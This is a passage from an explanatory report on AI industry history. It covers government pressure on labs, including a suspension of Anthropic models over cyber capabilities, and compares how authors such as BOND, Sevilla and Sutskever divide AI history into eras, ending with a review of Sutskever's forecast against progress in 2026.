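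Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests.

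No commercial rival could have made Anthropic withdraw its best model for nearly three weeks. Fear of misuse doesn't fully explain the government's order either, because OpenAI was offering selected partners GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could also find vulnerabilities and potentially test exploits, with no sign of similar controls. Kahn thought either Anthropic had not consulted enough agencies or the administration was singling it out for political reasons, or both. The text of the order might settle this, but the government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) analysed it.

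Open weights also limit what such an order can achieve. Less than five months after Fable 5 came out, anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher overall on Raschka's index, although open models lag further behind in cybersecurity.

The Pentagon has influenced the labs as a customer. In July 2025 it made agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Governments can therefore press labs to loosen a model's restrictions as well as tighten them.

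Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Less than two weeks earlier, ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal. The government could put this pressure on Anthropic because it had other labs to turn to. If all of them had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without a frontier model.

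### Which explanation fits which change

| Change | Best explanation | What competition contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Universities lost the frontier | Cost | Higher pay and larger training runs widened the gap |
| Labs came to depend on outside investors | Cost | Labs had to raise more money, sooner |
| Labs withheld GPT-2 and the largest OPT model | Fear of misuse | Probably little |
| Labs hid methods and delayed papers after 2022 | Competition | It was the main cause |
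| Followers released open weights | Competition | It gave them a reason to undercut the leaders |
| Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government pressure | Little, though the order helped its rivals |
| Chinese labs had fewer advanced chips | Government pressure | Little |

The case for competition as the cause is strongest for the publication rules. Costs had been rising for a decade and OpenAI had worried about misuse since at least 2018, yet the large labs kept describing their methods. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* says that companies reconsidered publishing when ChatGPT came out. Jeff Dean also gave a competitive reason for Google's new rule, saying that OpenAI had been reading Google's papers.

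The decision to keep the best models' weights private is harder to attribute to a single cause. A lab might do so to protect its sales of access to the model or to prevent misuse, and either reason would be enough on its own. Once a model is obsolete and better ones are free to download, only the lab's own commercial or legal interests can justify keeping it closed.

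## How do authors divide AI history around this shift?

Most authors who divide the history of AI put their main boundaries before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, in 2012, 2015, 2017 or 2020. They choose different years largely because they use different criteria, such as who builds the models, how much computing power training takes, or who controls the labs. The ChatGPT release is still a natural place to divide a history of competition between labs.

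### Who builds the models, and how large they are

BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from an investment firm, divides the history by whether universities or companies built more of the notable models. BOND calls 2003 to 2014 the "academia era" and the time since 2015 the "industry era". Its figures come from Stanford HAI, which uses Epoch AI's list, where companies overtook universities in 2015. BOND attributes the change to models' growing need for data, computing power and money.

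The year 2003 marks only the start of the chart's data. The 2015 boundary is more reliable because, although BOND warns that academic papers can take years to become well known, those from 2015 have had a decade. But a crossover date doesn't show whether companies led narrowly or dominated almost completely. Their share of the largest models reached 96% in 2021, so an author who asked when universities had almost disappeared from the frontier would choose a date closer to 2020.

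J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, put the move to industry much earlier. According to a 2016 discussion on the blog Bayesian Investor, Hall hypothesized that AI progress had sped up about a decade before because research had shifted from universities to companies. The blogger took Hall's main point to be that companies have more incentive than academics to work on questions that matter.

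The blogger agreed that something important had probably happened and that AI had begun to affect people faster, but doubted that it was approaching human intelligence any faster. Hypertext, the linked text of the Web, spread extremely quickly in the early 1990s once the internet was widely available, although the software itself had become little more powerful. Similarly, ChatGPT's launch changed how many people used language models much more than it changed what the models could do.

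Trends in the computing power used to train models give another dividing date in 2015. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months afterwards, as researchers took up deep learning. In late 2015 a group of much larger models appeared, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo. Large companies trained them, presumably because they had the budgets. Compute in this group doubled about every ten months, while smaller models continued on their earlier trend.

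Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that the large models formed a separate group. They first chose these models by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold for how far a model's compute exceeded that of others of its time. Their main estimate for the group used only 16 models. When they looked only at models that set a new record for compute, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015, so the third era depends on how the data are sorted.

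BOND's 2015 boundary does not independently confirm the one in the compute data. Jaime Sevilla later co-founded Epoch AI, whose list supplied BOND's figures, so some of the same people decided which models were important enough to count in both cases. The two measures still differ, and it makes sense that companies would overtake universities at about the time they began training unusually large models.

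Sevilla and colleagues published in February 2022, too early to say whether ChatGPT changed the trend. Their work is harder to extend now because the leading labs no longer disclose how much compute they use for their best models.

### New techniques and products

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, use milestone technologies to define three eras: machine learning until 2014, deep learning from 2015 to 2022, and generative AI since then. Only their scheme, among those covered here, has a main boundary at the end of 2022. They studied how natural scientists use AI and excluded the computer science papers that develop it. A boundary for users can reasonably come later than one for inventors, because a biologist gains little from a new technique until somebody turns it into a usable tool.

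Hao and colleagues found that, across 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025, the number using AI grew faster in each successive era. This doesn't show a sudden change in 2022, because steadily accelerating growth would have a higher average rate in later periods wherever an author divided them. They also describe their results for the generative AI era as preliminary.

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, borrow from evolutionary biology the idea that long periods of stability end in sudden change. They date new eras of AI from 1943, 1956, 1986, 2012 and 2017, each with its own dominant approach to computing. The current era begins with the transformer. They treat ChatGPT as a boundary between two shorter "epochs" within this era rather than the start of a new era, and they place similar boundaries at GPT-3 in June 2020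 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in September 2024.

They treat DeepSeek's January 2025 release, which erased $589 billion of market value and challenged Western dominance, as another sudden change. Their abstract includes it among the events that started epochs, but their detailed list of epochs omits it.

Baciak and colleagues also propose a formula for detecting such changes. If each p is one model's share of all use, the variety of models in use is

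H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

H is 0 if everyone uses one model and about 1.39 if four models have equal shares. A sudden change occurs when H rises faster than a critical rate. They did not get their dates from the formula, because they have not set the critical rate or measured H from real usage.

The test would also miss some of the largest upheavals, because it detects only rises in H. If a new product took all the users of four equally popular models, the market would change completely, but H would fall from 1.39 to 0. ChatGPT's first few months may have been partly like this, as a single product attracted most of the public's attention.

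### Ideas, scaling and benchmarks

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, divides AI history by what limits progress. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He thought another age of research was now beginning, "just with big computers".

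In the first period, as Sutskever described it, people tried many things and looked for interesting results. Then scaling laws and GPT-3 gave them a recipe for improving results by training larger networks with more data and computing power. Companies liked this because it was a low-risk investment, much more predictable than paying researchers to come up with something new. But text for pretraining is finite, and Sutskever doubted that scaling up another hundredfold would transform what models could do.

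He also argued that scaling had left the industry with more companies than ideas, and that new ideas had not needed the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he co-created in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64.

The age of scaling began with little increase in training compute. According to an analysis by Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, so the compute used to train the largest models had hardly grown in three years. GPT-3 mattered because it persuaded people that spending more on the same kind of model would reliably produce a better one, an argument that a company can take to investors.

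Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, ask instead how AI researchers decide what counts as progress. They use interviews, archives and computational analysis. In their first period, from 1955 to 1987, researchers mostly worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Researchers set their own goals, and the US government gave them large grants with little oversight. Rival camps could not agree which approach was working, the results disappointed funders, and funding shrank.

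From 1987 to 2011, the government steered the field towards benchmarks. Researchers competed to make the most accurate predictions on shared datasets, so a funder could compare two systems without understanding the theory behind either. Benchmarks also made it easier for newcomers to contribute. But a system got no credit for being easy to explain or cheap to run.

Deep learning took over in the third period, from 2012 to 2021. Koch and Peterson argue that it won because it benefited most from large datasets and better chips, not because of a major intellectual advance. Technology companies, which could supply both, began to replace the government as the main outside influence on research. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, in which researchers concentrated on building ever-larger deep-learning models and neglected alternatives.

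Sutskever makes much the same complaint when he says that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room". But he blames the success of one recipe after 2020, while Koch and Peterson trace the problem to an evaluation method the field adopted in the 1980s. If they are right, commercial competition strengthened a habit that government funders had encouraged decades earlier.

### Booms, winters and owners

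Authors have traditionally divided AI history into "summers", when enthusiasm and funding were high, and "winters", when both fell. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) combines 16 published illustrations of this history, each rescaled to run from −10 at its lowest point to +10 at its highest. The combined picture shows 1995 to 2010 as a winter.

They object that this leaves out the Semantic Web, an effort to make online information readable by software agents, which set off a research boom between 2000 and 2010. Their own method sets every chart's highest point to +10, so the combined picture can't show how the boom of the 1960s compared with today's in money or staff. Some of the charts' creators may also have repeated a story they learned from the others.

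In this version of the history, ChatGPT arrived during a boom and made it much larger. The next boundary could depend more on investors than on models. If investors stopped paying for data centres, the field would enter a funding winter even if its models were still improving.

Other authors focus on ownership. The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) compares the large AI companies to colonial empires, which took other people's resources and labour in the name of progress. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis follows DeepMind's relationship with Google. Both books are narratives that don't depend on formal periods, but their subjects suggest turning points well before 2022. In Hao's history of OpenAI, the arrival of investors in 2019 matters at least as much as the chatbot they helped fund.

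For DeepMind, the equivalent date is 2014, when Google bought it. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reports Mallaby's account of how Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman later tried to make the lab independent. They persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards this, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the lab go, but Google kept it. Axios argues that this failure became an advantage, because DeepMind could draw on Google's cash while OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise their own.

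The arrangement also had a drawback, which became clearer in August 2026 when Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind under Pichai. If DeepMind had been an independent company, its own board would have chosen its leader. By this criterion, the most important date in a lab's history may be the day it gives up the ability to refuse its funder, even if nothing visible changes for years.

### Where 2022 falls

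| Author | Criterion | Periods | Place of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOND | Who builds most notable models | Academia, 2003–2014; industry, from 2015 | Inside the industry era |
| Hall | Move of research into companies | Before and after about 2006 | Later than the claim |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Training compute | Before deep learning; deep learning, from 2010–2012; large-scale, from late 2015 | Study published before ChatGPT |
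| Hao and colleagues | Milestone technologies | Machine learning, to 2014; deep learning, 2015–2022; generative AI since | A main boundary |
| Baciak and colleagues | Dominant approach to computing | Eras starting in 1943, 1956, 1986, 2012 and 2017 | A minor boundary |
| Sutskever | What limits progress | Research, 2012–2020; scaling, 2020–2025; then research again | Inside the age of scaling |
| Koch and Peterson | How the field judges progress | Symbolic, 1955–1987; benchmarking, 1987–2011; deep learning, 2012–2021 | Just after the account ends |
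| Charts combined by Pitkäranta and Hyvönen | Money and mood | Alternating summers and winters, with a winter in 1995–2010 | Inside a summer |
| Karen Hao and Mallaby | Ownership and control | No formal periods | After OpenAI and DeepMind had accepted powerful funders |

The authors come closest to agreeing on 2012. Koch and Peterson, Sutskever, and Baciak and colleagues all start a period then, and Sevilla and colleagues got nearly the same results whether they started the deep-learning era in 2010 or 2012. Deep learning changed the technique, the hardware and the kind of employer that wanted AI researchers, so several criteria for dividing the history give a similar date.

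The lack of a boundary in 2022 doesn't always mean that a scheme treats the year as unimportant. Hall and Sevilla and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT came out, and Koch and Peterson chose to stop in 2021. The schemes of BOND, Sutskever, and Baciak and colleagues are more informative because they date from 2025 or 2026, well after ChatGPT's release, and still place larger breaks in other years.

None of these authors divided AI history by how willing labs were to explain their methods. Doing so would put a boundary in early 2023, when Google and OpenAI both began to share less. A history based on what labs publish can therefore have a break soon after ChatGPT's release, even if one based on computing power does not.

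### Three test cases

Each scheme's criterion leaves something out, as becomes clear when the scheme is applied to three very different kinds of event: Google's transformer paper of June 2017, OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm in March 2019, and DeepSeek's release of R1 with open weights in January 2025.

| Scheme | Transformer | OpenAI's profit-making arm | DeepSeek's R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOND | Company research in the industry era | No clear place for a nonprofit that adds a company | Another company model |
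| Hall | Fits the move to industry | Continues that move | Continues that move |
| Sevilla and colleagues | A design tested with modest compute | A way to pay for larger models | Another point on the compute chart |
| Hao and colleagues | Inside the deep-learning era | Not a technology | Inside the generative AI era |
| Baciak and colleagues | Starts the current era | Not a boundary | A sudden change within the era |
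| Sutskever | A success of the age of research | Comes a year before the age of scaling | Comes at the end of the age of scaling |
| Koch and Peterson | Inside the deep-learning era | Companies gain influence over research | After the account ends |
| Summers and winters | Inside a boom | Inside a boom | A market scare during a boom |
| Karen Hao and Mallaby | A company gives away a valuable design | A major change in who has power over a lab | A rival lets others run its model |

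Only Baciak and colleagues treat the transformer as a major boundary, because they divide the current era by the technique that made later language models possible. Sutskever sees it as proof that researchers can develop an important idea with few chips. BOND emphasizes that it came from Google. These descriptions are compatible, and a full history would need to include all three.

OpenAI's change in 2019, when the nonprofit created a company that could pay investors, hardly appears in the technical schemes because it did not immediately make any model more capable. But the investment made it possible to train the models that do appear in those schemes. Histories of technique are a poor guide to how competition developed, because an arrangement that later pushes a lab to sell products may look unimportant at first.

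R1 is the hardest to place because it was at once a cheaper rival, an open release and an example of reinforcement learning. Sutskever says reinforcement learning has replaced pretraining as the main thing companies scale. Investors reacted sharply to R1, but the big technology companies then planned even more capital spending for 2026. R1 therefore changed expectations about prices and Chinese labs without ending the boom. Its open weights also gave users some independence from American companies, though running it still took expensive chips.

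### Which disagreements are about facts

BOND puts a boundary in 2015, when companies overtook universities. Baciak and colleagues put one in 2017, when a new technique appeared, and Sutskever puts one in 2020, when people became confident in scaling. These dates mark different events, so all three can be right, and more data would not make them converge.

Hall's date conflicts with the evidence if he meant research on the leading models. Universities still produced about 65% of the most compute-intensive models in the early 2010s, several years after his proposed shift. He could be right about applied AI, such as the systems behind search and advertising, which lists of notable models may leave out. In that case, the disagreement would again be about what to count.

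How fast computing power grew is a clearer factual dispute. An OpenAI analysis of 15 systems by Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Lyzhov put the doubling time at more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues used a much larger dataset and found a doubling time of about 5.7 months for ordinary models between 2010 and 2022.

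Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months would multiply compute by about 200,000, while doubling every 5.7 months would multiply it by about 1,500. Someone who combined the two earlier analyses might conclude that an era of rapid growth ended in 2018. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the conflict to small samples and to treating ordinary and very large models as one trend. Their explanation of the earlier estimates is convincing, though it relies partly on separating those two groups of models, and they were unsure of that separation.

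Whether 1995 to 2010 was a winter depends on whether the term refers to public interest or to research. Public interest may well have been low, but research continued. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen document work on the Semantic Web, and Koch and Peterson describe statistical machine learning spreading through the field. Readers would misread the charts if they took a lack of excitement to mean a lack of progress.

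Authors also disagree about why deep learning succeeded. Koch and Peterson credit data and chips, while Sutskever emphasises ideas that researchers could test on small machines. Training designs from 2012 and 2020 on the same data with the same amount of compute would be one way to compare these explanations. The remaining difference in performance would measure how much the newer design helped.

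Even that experiment might not separate the two completely. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Researchers may be able to invent an idea with few chips but need many more to convince the rest of the field. Universities could then keep having good ideas while companies decide which ones become important.

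### Sutskever's forecast after a year

Sutskever's scheme includes a forecast that progress in 2026 begins to test. He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out" and estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Three days after the interview came out, he clarified on X that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

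The difference matters because progress in 2026 is evidence against a slowdown. OpenAI's models proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and its agents became much better at research tasks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

Progress was already speeding up before Sutskever spoke. Baciak and colleagues cite a study by Ho and colleagues, who combined dozens of benchmarks into one index and found that the best models' gains rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 around April 2024. Kwa and colleagues measured the length of software task that a model can complete on its own, and found that the doubling time of this length fell from seven months to four during 2024. These measures did not show progress slowing in 2025, even if scaling was running out of room.

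None of this refutes the clarified forecast, because a model can prove a famous conjecture and still learn less efficiently than a person. Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise badly, meaning what they learn on one kind of task helps them too little on another. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours but may do worse in a career than one who practised for 100. Models were also oddly inconsistent, in that they could solve hard problems and then fix one software bug by bringing back another.

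In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were still uneven: they did well at checking training runs but failed at most complex coding tasks for inference software. But people are uneven too, and the agents' weak areas have been improving. A better test would be to give a model an unfamiliar job with no more instruction than a new employee gets, then see whether it improves over several weeks without retraining. Without such a test, nobody can show that "something important" has arrived, because the phrase is too vague.

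Outsiders also can't easily tell whether 2026 was a year of research or of scaling. The leading labs publish their models' results but rarely enough about compute and training methods to show what caused an improvement. Sutskever would not explain his ideas to Patel, saying that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". If an age of research has returned, much of the work is happening in private, whereas between 2012 and 2020 other researchers could read about many of the most important discoveries within months.

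Sutskever has a commercial interest in his argument, since SSI had raised $3 billion when he spoke, far less than its largest rivals. He told Patel that the gap in research computing was smaller than it looked, because labs with products also have to spend money on serving customers, hiring salespeople and developing features, while SSI could stay out of the "rat race". Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting the cost of serving customers, which was more than SSI had raised in total.

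Sutskever insisted that SSI still had enough compute to prove its ideas. In July 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI and give it access to about ten times as much compute. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quotes him as saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". This fits what he told Patel about first proving an idea on a modest budget. It also suggests that research and scaling are stages in developing an idea, and that labs can be at different stages in the same year.

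Nvidia said it had seen SSI's secret research and found significant progress. Nvidia's opinion is informed, but the company also invests in SSI and supplies it, and SSI had released no notable model or research paper by then. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might soon show its first product. A model that learned a new job from far less data than its rivals needed would be the best evidence that Sutskever was right about what scaling had failed to achieve.
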